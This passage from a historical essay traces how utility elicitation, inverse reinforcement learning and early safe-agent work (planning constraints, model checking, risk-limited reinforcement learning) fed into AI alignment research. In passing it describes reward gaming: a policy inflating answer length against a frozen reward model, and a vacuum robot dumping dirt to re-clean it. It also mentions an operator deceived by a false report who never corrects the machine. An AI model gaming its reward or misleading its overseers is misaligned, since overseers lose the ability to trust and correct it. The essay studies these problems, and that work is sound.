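| Copying, then maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% |
| Copying, then the learned reward, refitted during training | 85.8% |
| Copying, then the learned reward, frozen | 58.1% |

The frozen reward failed because it favoured length, which the named features made easy to find. The model's average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, and the classifier eventually rated the model's answers as more expert than the experts' own. Refitting the classifier against the model's latest answers kept the average near 648 tokens. The endless rallies in Pong also arose because the reward model stopped learning while the policy kept changing.

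The other advantages were less consistent. With a model from a different family, the learned reward raised the win rate from 50.1 percent after copying to 61.8 percent, but simply maximising the two scores raised it to 75.9 percent. Using hand-made features also brought back their limits, since a reward based on a classifier that can't detect whether an answer is true can't favour true answers.

Other recent methods keep the 2004 idea of matching averages but drop its hand-made features. Wiliński and colleagues describe a 2026 method that trains a language model until its answers produce the same average activity inside a frozen network as the demonstrations do. They also describe work from 2024 that applies max-margin inverse reinforcement learning to models trained with RLHF, to recover the reward those models seem to follow. This is close to the comparison Leike and colleagues had in mind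 when they defined the gap between a reward model and an agent's behaviour.

GPT-5.1 wrote the expert demonstrations for the main experiment in the 2026 paper by Wiliński and colleagues, which used no human experts despite its title. The model had instructions for each audience, so the recovered reward describes how one language model answers when told to address an adult or a child.

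## Did utility elicitation cross over as well?

Reward modeling relies on asking people questions, as utility elicitation did, but the 2017 paper that made it practical cites none of the early work on elicitation. Parts of that work did reach alignment research, mostly indirectly. Researchers on inverse reinforcement learning adopted its statistical methods but not its practice of asking questions. Preference-based reinforcement learning adopted its rules for choosing questions, and the 2017 paper drew on that research in a remark about future work. A 2018 paper on side effects used minimax regret directly. Russell and Abbeel, who did early work on inverse reinforcement learning, helped write the CIRL paper, but none of the pioneers of elicitation played a similar role in CIRL or reward modeling.

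### Learning utilities by watching

A year after the program for prenatal testing, two of its designers were looking for a way to learn people's utilities without asking. In *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior*, Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit (2001) inferred utilities from what people do. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, cite that paper for the objection that some questions are too hard to answer and that interviews are prone to error.

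Hansen, Lok and Poulsen (2005), in *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing*, explain how the 2001 method works. The observer knows the person's decision tree, including all the probabilities, and assumes that the person always picks the option with the highest expected utility. Each choice then gives a linear inequality in her utilities. If the patient who values partial relief at u chooses the drug over surgery with a 60 percent chance of a cure, u must be at least 0.6. If she would accept surgery with an 85 percent chance, u is at most 0.85.

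The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) points out that these inequalities resemble Ng and Russell's. They also leave the same kind of ambiguity, which Ng and Russell resolved by looking for wide margins. After the patient's first choice, the drug's lead over surgery is u − 0.6, which is largest when u is 1, so a margin rule would set u to 1, meaning that she finds partial relief as good as a cure. Chajewska and colleagues instead started from a prior over utility functions, updated it on the observed choices, and sampled a utility function from the result. If the prior is uniform, the average value of u after the first choice is 0.8. A more informative prior could come from other patients' utilities, as in Chajewska and Koller's work.

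The 2001 method also differs from inverse reinforcement learning in that it infers utilities for the outcomes at the ends of a decision tree, rather than rewards received along the way. The tree needs a separate node for every possible history, so it grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This is manageable for a few medical choices but not for a drive along a highway, where a Markov decision process can reuse states.

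Utilities of outcomes do have the advantage of including a person's attitude to risk. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) give the example of someone choosing between a certain €50 and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. She may well gamble if she has already earned €1,000, but take the €50 if she has earned nothing. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that her choice depends only on her present state and that she maximises expected total reward. Lazzati and Metelli therefore apply a utility function to the total reward, and show how to learn that function when the rewards are known.

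Observers in the 2001 setting also had to account for choices they had not seen. Someone's first decision depends on what she plans to do later, so an observer who does not know her plans has to loosen the inequalities to allow for every plan she might have. An earlier program by Hansen and colleagues, which builds the same set of inequalities, produced utilities that explained only about 80 percent of the decisions already observed.

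Chajewska and colleagues also assumed that the person is not running a similar algorithm to predict the observer, since the two could then predict each other's predictions forever. This kind of mutual reasoning later became the subject of CIRL.

In 2008, Zhang and Parkes listed the 2001 paper beside Ramachandran and Amir's as an extension of inverse reinforcement learning to a Bayesian framework. The 2001 paper came from elicitation researchers and appeared six years before Ramachandran and Amir's. The two strands were therefore close from early on, but the elicitation work that fitted most easily into inverse reinforcement learning was the kind that did not involve asking people questions.

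### Asking about rewards

Boutilier moved in the other direction and brought questions to Markov decision processes. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, argued that a system can often learn how the world works from data, but that rewards differ from user to user and are rarely observable. Their program keeps a set of reward functions that fit what it knows, and looks for the policy f that gives the smallest value of

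the maximum over reward functions r and rival policies g of (r · g − r · f).

Here f and g give the discounted time each policy spends on each action in each state. They are Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations, with one feature for each state-action pair.

The program asks whether the reward for a given action in a given state is at least b, which an interviewer can put to a person as a standard gamble. One simple rule is to ask about the reward with the widest range of possible values. Regan and Boutilier's better rule multiplies the width of each range by the time spent taking that action in that state, either by the recommended policy or by the rival policy that could outperform it by the most. The program then asks about the middle of the range with the highest product. It therefore asks nothing about a state that neither policy enters, however uncertain the rewards there are.

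They tested both rules on 20 random problems, each with 50 unknown rewards, and generated the answers from a hidden reward function. The better rule found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. By then, the total width of the ranges was still 68 percent of what it had been at the start. The simple rule reduced the total to 16 percent, but its policies improved more slowly. A larger problem, in which two servers shared computing resources, had 900 unknown rewards. There, the better rule brought regret close to zero after 200 questions, which covered only about 12 percent of the rewards.

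Regan and Boutilier cited Ng and Russell and noted that observed behaviour could supply constraints of the same form as answers. They also saw a difficulty that later affected reward modeling. People may call a state good because it leads to other good states, and so confuse its reward with its long-term value, much as Christiano and colleagues' contractors did with the racing game Enduro. Regan and Boutilier suggested that future programs might separate the two by asking people to compare trajectories, although trajectories might contain a lot of irrelevant detail. Eight years later, Christiano and colleagues based their system on comparisons of short clips.

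### Inverse reinforcement learning as elicitation

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, made the connection between the two fields explicit. They argued that inferring a reward function from behaviour is a case of an older statistical problem, that of finding out what a decision-maker prefers. An observer should therefore state two kinds of prior belief: how likely each reward function is, and how likely a person with that reward function is to follow each policy. After seeing states s₁, s₂, … and actions a₁, a₂, …, the probability of a reward function is proportional to

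its prior probability × the average over policies π of [ π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × … ],

where the average gives each policy the probability it has for a person with that reward function. The transition probabilities cancel, because they are the same whatever she wants.

Ramachandran and Amir had fixed in advance how carefully the expert chooses, but Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis let the observer learn this too. The courier chose the smooth detour over the cobbled shortcut three times out of four. From these choices, the observer was 88 percent sure that he minds jolts if α, her confidence in his choices, was 1, and 55 percent sure if α was 0.1. If she thinks both values equally likely, she ends up 71 percent sure.

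An apprentice that reaches this conclusion can do better than its teacher. If the detour is worth 2 to the courier and the shortcut 1, his own choices earn 1.75 on average, while an apprentice that always takes the detour earns 2. In Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's experiments, on random problems and mazes with noisy demonstrators, their main method beat the demonstrator in every setting. Ng and Russell's linear program, Ramachandran and Amir's method and Syed and Schapire's algorithm did not improve on the demonstrator on average. The comparison favoured the main method because the demonstrators followed the softmax rule it assumes.

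Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis cite Boutilier's 2002 model of an interview as an example of a planning problem they leave aside. They write that they do not deal with active elicitation, but hope their method will be useful to researchers who do. Their paper therefore restates inverse reinforcement learning in the language of elicitation without adding a way to choose questions, which had been the main achievement of Chajewska, Koller, Parr and Boutilier.

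Some researchers who later worked on alignment arrived at similar statistical methods by other routes. Evans's MIT thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, draws on utility theory and revealed preference from economics, on inverse reinforcement learning and on cognitive science. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman use what they call "Bayesian inverse planning". They start with a prior over utility functions and update it on a person's choices, much as the 2001 paper did.

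### Questions that people answer by acting

Safety motivated *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), which cites Bostrom and the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* on the danger of badly specified rewards. In its setting, a machine does many tasks for the same person. Each task has its own known reward, such as points for parking a car. The person adds a reward θ, unknown to the machine, that stays the same across tasks and might cover courtesy to other drivers. A machine that knew only the task reward might park the car perfectly but block in the neighbours' cars.

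In their first result, the machine chooses the tasks. In every state s, it sets the task reward R(s) and lets the person either stay for good or go to a reference state, where the reward is zero. If she stays, θ(s) + R(s) is at least zero, and if she leaves, it is at most zero. Suppose her θ for a garden is 0.3, and the machine starts with only the bounds −1 and 1. With R at 0 she stays, so θ is at least 0. With R at −0.5 she leaves, so θ is at most 0.5. With R at −0.25 she stays, so θ is at least 0.25. Each demonstration covers all the states at once, so seven tasks are enough to find every θ(s) to within 0.01, no matter how many states there are.

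This is Regan and Boutilier's question about whether a reward is at least b, except that the person answers by acting. In a footnote, Amin and colleagues cite Chajewska, Koller and Parr's 2000 paper, two papers by Regan and Boutilier, and one by Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, and say that their own first result "uses similar techniques". They say they do not discuss this literature because they learn purely from behaviour. They assign it to economics, although all four papers appeared at AI or machine learning conferences.

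Their references omit the closest precedent, in which Zhang and Parkes had already combined inverse reinforcement learning with changes to the rewards. Zhang and Parkes imagined a teacher using gold stars, or a firm using discounts, to influence someone's behaviour without knowing her reward function. They rejected direct questions because nobody can make her answer them. Their program guesses her reward function and offers incentives that would work if the guess were right. If she does something else, the guess is wrong, and her new behaviour supplies further inequalities that her reward function must satisfy.

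The woman who always goes to room B shows only that she likes it at least as much as room A. But if she ignores a bonus of 2 for every step in A and accepts a bonus of 3, B is worth between 2 and 3 more to her than A. Zhang and Parkes had to assume that she does not consider future offers, since otherwise she might hold out for a larger bonus. In their experiments, with up to 20 states and 5 actions, the program needed very few rounds. Amin and colleagues probably came up with their version independently.

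A household robot cannot rearrange its owner's life to learn about her, so Amin and colleagues' main result allows the tasks to arrive in any order, even one designed to cause trouble. The machine proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of the best by more than ε, the person is "surprised" and demonstrates what she would have done. The machine keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in as many dimensions as there are unknown rewards, which contains every θ it still considers possible, and acts as if the centre were correct. Each surprise rules out the half of the ellipsoid on one side of a cut through the centre, and the machine draws a new, smaller ellipsoid around the rest. With d unknown rewards, each between −1 and 1, the number of surprises can never exceed

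2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d/ε).

For ten unknown rewards and an ε of 0.1, the limit is about 1,065 surprises, however many tasks there are. Amin and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, the number of surprises grows at least in proportion to d × log(1/ε) for any algorithm. The machine can stay within the limit without ever learning θ. If every task is alike, it can keep copying the first demonstration without learning anything about what she would want in other tasks.

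The person has to notice when the machine does badly. Amin and colleagues say that if she fails to realise a policy could be better, it should arguably not count as a mistake. This is hard to accept when safety is the concern. In Soares's example, the operator believes a false report that her friend is safe, so she would not be surprised and would never correct the machine.

### How a rule for choosing questions travelled

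Utility elicitation reached reward modeling through recommender systems, which are programs that suggest products. In 2010 Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier studied how such a program should choose a few options to show a user. They judged each set by the expected utility of the option the user would pick from it.

Viappiani and Boutilier proved that, when people answer without error, the best set of options to recommend is also the best single question to ask. Suppose a program is 60 percent sure that a courier minds jolts and 40 percent sure that he cares only about speed. The best ride it has found so far is worth 8 to him in the first case and 4 in the second, or 6.4 on average. The program can show him this ride beside either a slightly better one, worth 8.2 or 4.2, or a fast, rough one, worth 2 or 10. He would pick the slightly better ride in both cases, for an average of 6.6. The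 rough ride averages only 5.2 on its own, but he would pick it if he cares only about speed and pick the old ride if he minds jolts. That gives an average of 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 10 = 8.8, so the program should show him the rough ride beside the old one.

Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag adapted this rule in 2012 for a robot that shows a new behaviour to an expert, who judges whether it is better than the best one so far. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that their basic approach was the same as Akrour's, so reward modeling descends partly from Boutilier's work.

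But the rule itself was only partly adopted. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation and found that it made performance worse on some tasks. They wrote that they would ideally choose questions by the expected value of information, an idea for which they cited Akrour and colleagues, but they left this to future work. The difference matters when the models disagree about something irrelevant. For example, if they disagree about which of two crashes is worse, the 2017 system may ask a person, whereas Chajewska, Koller and Parr's program would not, because no sensible policy would lead to either crash.

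Researchers also added questions to inverse reward design, whose inventors had hoped that a robot could ask about unfamiliar things such as lava. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Sören Mindermann, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had the robot ask the designer to compare reward functions, and chose the comparisons that would reveal most about what she wanted. This way of choosing questions is closer to Abbas's entropy rule than to value of information.

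Meanwhile, elicitation continued in its own field, decision support. Benabbou and Perny's *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems* (2017) cites the 2000 and 2001 papers by Chajewska and colleagues and work by Regan and Boutilier, and takes its regret calculations from Wang and Boutilier. Their program elicits preferences as it works backwards through a decision tree, so that it can discard most plans before comparing them. They used standard gambles about one outcome at a time, whereas Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare behaviours. Benabbou and Perny thought that plans with many possible outcomes were too complex for people to compare.

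### Minimax regret and side effects

The clearest case of direct reuse is *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2018), by Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh. Singh had also worked on repeated inverse reinforcement learning. The paper concerns a robot that might change things its user cares about while doing a job for her. The robot changes only what it knows she permits. It can ask about a limited number of other things, and it chooses the questions that minimize its largest possible regret.

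Suppose a robot can reach a switch in 10 minutes by a route that disturbs nothing, in 4 by crossing a rug, or in 6 by moving a box, and it can ask only one question about what it may disturb. If it asks about the rug and the answer is no, it takes the long route and loses up to 4 minutes, because moving the box might have been fine. If it asks about the box and the answer is no, it could lose 6 minutes, because crossing the rug might have been fine. It should therefore ask about the rug, which limits its possible loss to 4 minutes.

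Zhang, Durfee and Singh took their criterion from the elicitation literature, along with the heuristic they tested their method against, which was another of Viappiani and Boutilier's. Their paper brings together the decision rule, the choice of questions and the safety motive. Their method also avoids one weakness of Wang and Boutilier's guarantee, because the robot leaves alone anything it has not asked about. But the robot can protect only the features its designers have listed, so if the rug is not one of them, the robot will walk across it without asking.

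### Language models as interviewers

Language models can generate questions about things nobody listed in advance. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin, Noah Goodman and Jacob Andreas used models to interview people about topics such as what they like to read, and then to predict their judgements in new cases. The interviews were often more informative than instructions people wrote themselves. The models generated questions without calculating the expected value of an answer.

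Later work brought some of the calculation back. In 2024, Kunal Handa and colleagues, including Goodman, used a language model to suggest relevant features and phrase the questions. A separate program kept a probability distribution over the weight the person gave each feature and chose the most informative comparison. In 2025, Jimmy Wang and colleagues trained a language model to predict a person's further answers from her earlier ones, and used it to pick the question that would most reduce uncertainty about the answers she had not yet given. They tested this on tasks including opinion polls and student assessments.

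Both methods measure information much as Abbas did in 2004. This similarity is weak evidence that they derive from Abbas's work, because in 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley had already proposed measuring an experiment by its expected information. Anyone who chooses questions this way could have started from Lindley's proposal.

A language model might generate questions about the children a pregnant woman already has, which the program for prenatal testing could not do. But that program could use its list of outcomes and utility scale to estimate how much she would lose if the questions ended there. A model that improvises its questions has no such estimate, and so no comparable way to determine when it has enough information to advise her.

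## Which other early work on safe agents was left behind?

The methods described so far are all ways to find out what a person wants. Other researchers of the same period tried to make agents safe by having people write down what an agent must not do. Alignment researchers knew of three such lines of research, in automated planning, formal verification and reinforcement learning, but built little on them.

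### Clearing a disk without losing files

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) takes its title from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In one example, a user tells a "softbot" to bring disk use below 90 percent, and it deletes irreplaceable files without first copying them to tape. A softbot is a program that runs errands on a computer. In another, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway.

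Their agent is a classical planner. It has a list of facts about the world and a list of actions, each with the facts it makes true or false, and it searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. Weld and Etzioni added two kinds of standing instruction. The first, dont-disturb(C), forbids the agent to make the condition C false at any point. If W₀ is the state of the world when the user gives her command, a plan obeys the instruction when

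everything that satisfies C in W₀ still satisfies C after each action in the plan.

The second, restore(C), only requires C to hold again at the end. For example, a softbot that decompresses old mail files to search them should compress them again afterwards. Unlike dont-disturb, which overrides the user's orders, restore is dropped if it conflicts with the goal itself.

To protect her files, a user could write, for every file f,

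dont-disturb(f is on tape, or f is on the disk).

Now the softbot considers deleting a file called paper.tex. Before adding this action to its plan, it compares each effect of the action with each constraint and works out when the two would conflict. Deleting the file means that it is no longer on the disk, so the constraint fails exactly when there is no copy on tape. The planner can respond to such a conflict in four ways:

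- disavow it, if the effect was already true at the start and the action therefore changes nothing;
- confront it, if the action has this effect only in some circumstances, by making sure those circumstances do not arise;
- evade it, by making another part of the constraint true;
- refuse the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

The file exists and deletion always removes it, so the first two responses are unavailable. The softbot must either copy paper.tex to tape before deleting it or leave it alone. If it finds no safe plan, it should refuse the user's request. The check takes little compute, since its running time is proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint.

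For restore, the planner first finds a safe plan for the goal and then adds clean-up goals. This can fail if the first stage chooses an action that makes a mess that can't be undone, when another action would have made no mess. Weld and Etzioni had not run into this problem in the cases they tried, and they pointed out that most actions in kitchens and on computers are reversible.

Both instructions refer to the initial state, so the user doesn't have to describe the state she wants in detail. But she must name every kind of condition that matters, and somebody must list all the effects of every action. Weld and Etzioni also assumed that the agent knows the initial state completely, that its actions have predictable results, and that only the agent changes the world.

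Weld and Etzioni's constraints do not allow for degrees of importance. If the tape drive is broken, the softbot protects an old shopping list as firmly as a thesis, even when the disk is about to fill up. A method that learned preferences would have to infer which files matter and how much, perhaps from the ones the user opens or copies. Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a utility function, which would settle such trade-offs, but decided against it because the agent might have to compare every possible plan to find the best one. They did not discuss how the agent could learn such a function.

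They came closest to value learning when they asked whether an agent should also prevent harm by other people, or clean up after them. The agent doesn't know what anyone else is trying to do, so it might start tidying while someone is still working. To know when to stop, it would have to infer that person's goal, much as Fern and colleagues' assistant later did.

### Agents that learn within proven limits

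Weld and Etzioni had subtitled their paper "a call to arms". In 2000 Diana Gordon of the US Naval Research Laboratory answered it in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*. Her agents revise their own plans as they learn, so a plan that was proved safe may become unsafe after the next revision.

Gordon replaced Asimov's law with specific properties that a computer can check, such as "Never delete a user's file". Her main example is a lander on another planet with two rovers, one that collects samples far away and one that carries them to the lander. Each has a plan written as a finite-state automaton, a set of states, such as "collecting" and "delivering", with rules for moving between them. One required property is that the second rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting to Earth. Another is that whenever the first rover delivers, the lander eventually receives something.

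A model checker is a program that tests such properties by searching every combination of states that the plans can reach. It either confirms the property or produces a counterexample. The three plans have two, two and three states, so there are at most 12 combinations. Each additional two-state rover doubles that maximum, and ten more would raise it to 12,288. An agent that repeats the whole search after every small change may respond too slowly to be useful.

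Gordon proved that an agent can make some changes to its plan without a new search. A plan allows a certain set of action sequences, and it has a property if every sequence in the set has it. Deleting an option, or narrowing the conditions under which the agent may take it, adds no new sequences, so every property that held before still holds. If the lander's transmitter breaks, the lander can delete "transmit" from its plan without rechecking those properties. An agent that deletes too much may end up with a useless plan, which it has to check for separately. Adding an option can introduce new sequences, so properties that held before may no longer hold.

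Other changes move a condition from one transition to another. If such a change makes no new state or action reachable, the agent still never does anything forbidden, but it may fail to do something required. Suppose that after the far rover delivers, a plan moves to a state in which the lander receives. If the agents learn to stay in the same state instead, the rover could keep delivering forever while the lander never receives anything.

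For changes without a guarantee, Gordon wrote algorithms that recheck only the altered part of the plan and whatever depends on it. In her tests, one of them was up to half a billion times faster than standard verification.

All this assumes that people can state the properties precisely and describe the agents' behaviour with a finite number of states. A method that learned from people would have to infer the properties, which is difficult even with good records. If no delivery in the records overlaps with a transmission, the operators may have been avoiding the overlap, or the occasion may never have arisen. The model checker could then prove only that the plan satisfies the inferred property, which might be wrong.

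### A limit on the chance of disaster

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so it may select a policy that usually does very well but occasionally ends in disaster. In 1994 Heger studied choosing policies by their worst possible outcome, and proposed a variant that ignores bad outcomes whose probability is below a chosen threshold. Peter Geibel suggested another definition of risk in 2001, which he and Fritz Wysotzki developed in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2005). They had in mind systems such as a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure rises too high.

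The designer lists the "error states" that the process should not enter. The risk of a policy π, starting from state x, is

ρ(x) = the probability that the process ever enters an error state if it starts in x and follows π.

She also sets a limit ω on this risk, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest value V that stays within that limit. The agent can learn the risk the same way it learns the value. Each run scores 1 if it ends in an error state and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, so the expected score is the probability of an error.

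Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm maximises ξV − ρ, where V is the value and ρ is the risk. It gradually raises the weight ξ until the risk exceeds the limit ω. For example, a plant might have three settings. The gentle one yields 50 with a 0.1 percent risk of explosion, the normal one 80 with a 1 percent risk, and the hard one 100 with a 5 percent risk. As ξ rises, the best setting changes from gentle to normal at 0.0003, and from normal to hard at 0.002. If ω is 2 percent, the algorithm keeps the normal setting.

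The designer could get the same result by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an explosion occurs. Any penalty between 500 and about 3,333 would make the normal setting best. But she would not know in advance how much risk a given penalty would lead the agent to take, and Geibel and Wysotzki thought it inappropriate to count an explosion as lost yield when lives were at stake. Their method lets her specify how much risk she accepts instead of a penalty for an explosion.

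The algorithm does not always find the best policy within the risk limit. A fourth setting that yielded 82 with a 1.9 percent risk would be allowed and would be better than the normal setting, but no value of ξ would select it. Geibel and Wysotzki describe the algorithm as heuristic. They applied it successfully to controlling a tank that feeds a distillation column. The inflow varies at random, and the controller has to hold the outflow steady while keeping the tank's level and the concentrations within set ranges.

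Here people must specify the error states and the acceptable risk. A machine could instead watch an experienced operator who knows all three settings and chooses the normal one. If it assumed that she maximises yield minus the expected loss from an explosion, it could infer that she considers an explosion as bad as losing between 500 and 3,333 units of yield. Ng and Russell's algorithms derive the same kind of inequality from behaviour. The machine would have more difficulty learning which states she regards as errors, because a good operator rarely enters them.

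### What alignment researchers cited

Two influential research agendas cite this work, so it was not simply forgotten. One is *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, which formed the basis of an open letter with over 8,000 signatures. It quotes Weld and Etzioni's warning that society will reject autonomous agents unless there is "some credible means of making them safe". It also cites a 2006 chapter that Gordon published about her research under her later name, Diana Spears.

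Russell and colleagues mention both works only briefly. They use the quotation to support the case for working on safety, and they cite the chapter alongside another paper for the idea that designers can fix parts of a learning agent's behaviour in advance. They explain neither planning with dont-disturb nor Gordon's theorems. They give inverse reinforcement learning little more space, but they say what it does and suggest that it may be a viable way for machines to learn values, citing Russell's own papers of 1998 and 2000.

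The other agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), begins its list of research problems with side effects. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way. This is the same problem as the pothole and the deleted files. Yet the section on side effects does not mention Weld and Etzioni, and credits an informal version of the problem to a 2012 piece by Stuart Armstrong. Their 1994 paper appears only near the end of the agenda, in one sentence about earlier calls for work on safety.

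A closer look at Weld and Etzioni's work would have been useful. Amodei and colleagues consider penalising a robot for any difference between the world's current and initial states, and point out that such a robot would also resist changes made by nature or by other agents. Weld and Etzioni had found a similar problem when they considered extending "restore" to everybody. Their basic version avoids it only because they assumed that only the agent changes the world.

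However, their planner could not have solved the problem that Amodei and colleagues set. It may be impossible to list every way a robot can do damage, so Amodei and colleagues wanted methods that would also work for the ones nobody had thought of. One of their suggestions was to learn a general penalty for side effects from many different tasks. For instance, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

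*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by contrast, drew on risk-sensitive reinforcement learning as a field, although neither Heger nor Geibel is among its 170 references. Amodei and colleagues call safe exploration, meaning how an agent can try things out without causing a disaster, arguably the most studied of the problems they discuss, and refer readers to two surveys. They describe methods that optimise the worst case and methods that keep the probability of a very bad result small, which are the approaches that Heger and Geibel had taken. They add that nobody had yet tested these methods with deep neural networks and suggest that some could be adapted.

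Leike and colleagues call the 1994 paper an informal treatment of alignment. That description is reasonable for alignment in general, since the paper covers only two kinds of constraint, but for those two it gives formal definitions, a planning algorithm and an analysis of the running time.

### Where the work continued

Researchers outside alignment took up Gordon's work. Luke Muehlhauser, who had co-written the 2012 paper on inferring values from behaviour, interviewed her for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and she named three groups that had built on it. After she gave a talk at NASA's Ames research centre around 2000, researchers there began a series of projects on adaptive aircraft control. They checked their systems at run time, testing for stability and performance instead of properties written in logic. John Rushby's group at SRI International, a research institute,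 kept her model checking at first but later moved towards run-time monitoring, like the NASA researchers. At the University of Southern California, Milind Tambe and others checked safety constraints on teams of people and machines, using POMDPs as plans. She also mentioned researchers at Honeywell, who began building on her rechecking algorithms in 2005.

This is her own account of her influence, and it may be incomplete for Tambe. She dates his group's first paper on the subject to 2006, but *Revisiting Asimov's First Law: A Response to the Call to Arms* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2001) came earlier. The phrase "Call to Arms" comes from Weld and Etzioni, so Tambe's interest probably began with their paper.

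Gordon also had a personal connection with the people who wrote about long-term AI safety. In 2008 and 2009 she sat on the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's panel on the future of AI, and Russell and colleagues present their research agenda as continuing such efforts. By the time of the interview, she preferred run-time checks to formal proofs, which she had always found hard to scale to complex problems.

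Research on side effects grew quickly from 2018, but mostly in a different mathematical setting from the symbolic planning of Weld and Etzioni. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) lists recent papers on the subject, including the one that used minimax regret to choose a robot's questions, and notes that nearly all use Markov decision processes or something similar. It proposes that researchers on symbolic planning should work on the problem too.

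Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, define a harmful side effect by how it changes other agents' ability to act. They reduce the search for a plan with few such effects to the standard problem of finding the plan with the lowest total penalty. On this view, deleting a colleague's only copy of a paper is bad because she can no longer finish it. The user no longer has to list protected conditions one by one, but the planner needs to know something about the other agents.

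Planning research also still uses hand-written prohibitions. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies plans in which a given condition must stay false throughout, and shows how a planner can learn to recognise states from which it can no longer avoid that condition. This requirement is slightly stricter than dont-disturb, which allows violations that existed before the agent began. The similarity doesn't show that Steinmetz and colleagues took the idea from the 1994 paper, because a condition that must never come true is simple enough to think of independently.

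## Why did inverse reinforcement learning cross over when its neighbours did not?

Alignment researchers mostly just cited work on hand-written constraints, whereas the CIRL paper drew ideas, theorems and two of its four authors from inverse reinforcement learning. Five things could explain the difference. Some of the method's inventors later worked on safety. It used the mathematics of reinforcement learning, robotics researchers kept using it after 2004, and it suited the question alignment researchers were asking between 2011 and 2014. New safety organisations also funded it. But most of these are also true of one neighbour or another that alignment researchers barely used.

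### Russell's turn to safety

When Russell posed the problem in 1998, he had biology and robotics in mind. He also knew that a badly chosen objective can go wrong. Russell and colleagues repeat an example from the 2010 edition of his textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner is told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. They say the requirement should have been a clean floor, but a person would still have to write that objective.

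Russell told Quanta Magazine that in 2014, on sabbatical in Paris, he was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* when it occurred to him that the purpose of AI had to do with "the aggregate quality of human experience". He did not see how a machine could know what that was. A few months later, he discussed his old method, inverse reinforcement learning, with Nick Bostrom at a meeting on AI governance at the German foreign ministry. He realised then that machines that were unsure what people wanted could use the method to learn more.

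His student Dylan Hadfield-Menell gives a matching account in a 2018 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell*. He was working on robotics when, towards the end of his first year as a doctoral student, his adviser came back from a sabbatical and began talking about value alignment and existential risk. This was probably in 2014, since Hadfield-Menell was in his fifth year when interviewed. About a year later, he made value alignment his main subject.

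Both men were speaking years later, and people tend to make such stories neater when they retell them. But Russell had made the connection by 2015, when he, Dewey and Tegmark published a research agenda suggesting inverse reinforcement learning as a way for machines to learn values.

### Abbeel and Ng

Andrew Ng co-wrote both the 2000 paper and the 2004 paper, so judging by authorship he had a closer connection with the early algorithms than Russell or Abbeel. He did not follow Russell into AI safety research. In 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

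Pieter Abbeel, who had developed apprenticeship learning with Ng at Stanford, did become involved. By 2014 he was in Russell's department at Berkeley, and he, Russell and Anca Dragan all advised Hadfield-Menell. When Russell came back with a new use for inverse reinforcement learning, he had a colleague who was one of the people who knew it best, and they had a student with the right training.

Ng's case shows that inventing a method does not lead people to apply it to safety. Inverse reinforcement learning differed from its neighbours because one of its inventors changed his mind about what it was for, and he was at a place where others could help him.

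None of the pioneers of utility elicitation did the same, though Russell almost certainly knew of their subject. Ron Parr, who helped design the program for prenatal testing, had worked with him in the 1990s, and the first paper on inverse reinforcement learning cited Keeney and Raiffa's classic on elicitation. Russell and colleagues also thank David Parkes, who had combined inverse reinforcement learning with incentives in 2008, for his feedback on their agenda. But when they discuss other ways to learn values, their example is a 2005 paper by Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani on learning preferences with a statistical method called Gaussian processes, and they do not mention Chajewska, Koller, Parr or Boutilier there.

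### A small change to a familiar model

Hadfield-Menell says in the 2018 interview that he and Russell saw misspecified objectives as a bug in the theory of AI. A Markov decision process assumes that the reward function is given. He thought the assumption had been reasonable for making progress, but that it had "put blinders on the field" about the importance of getting the objective right.

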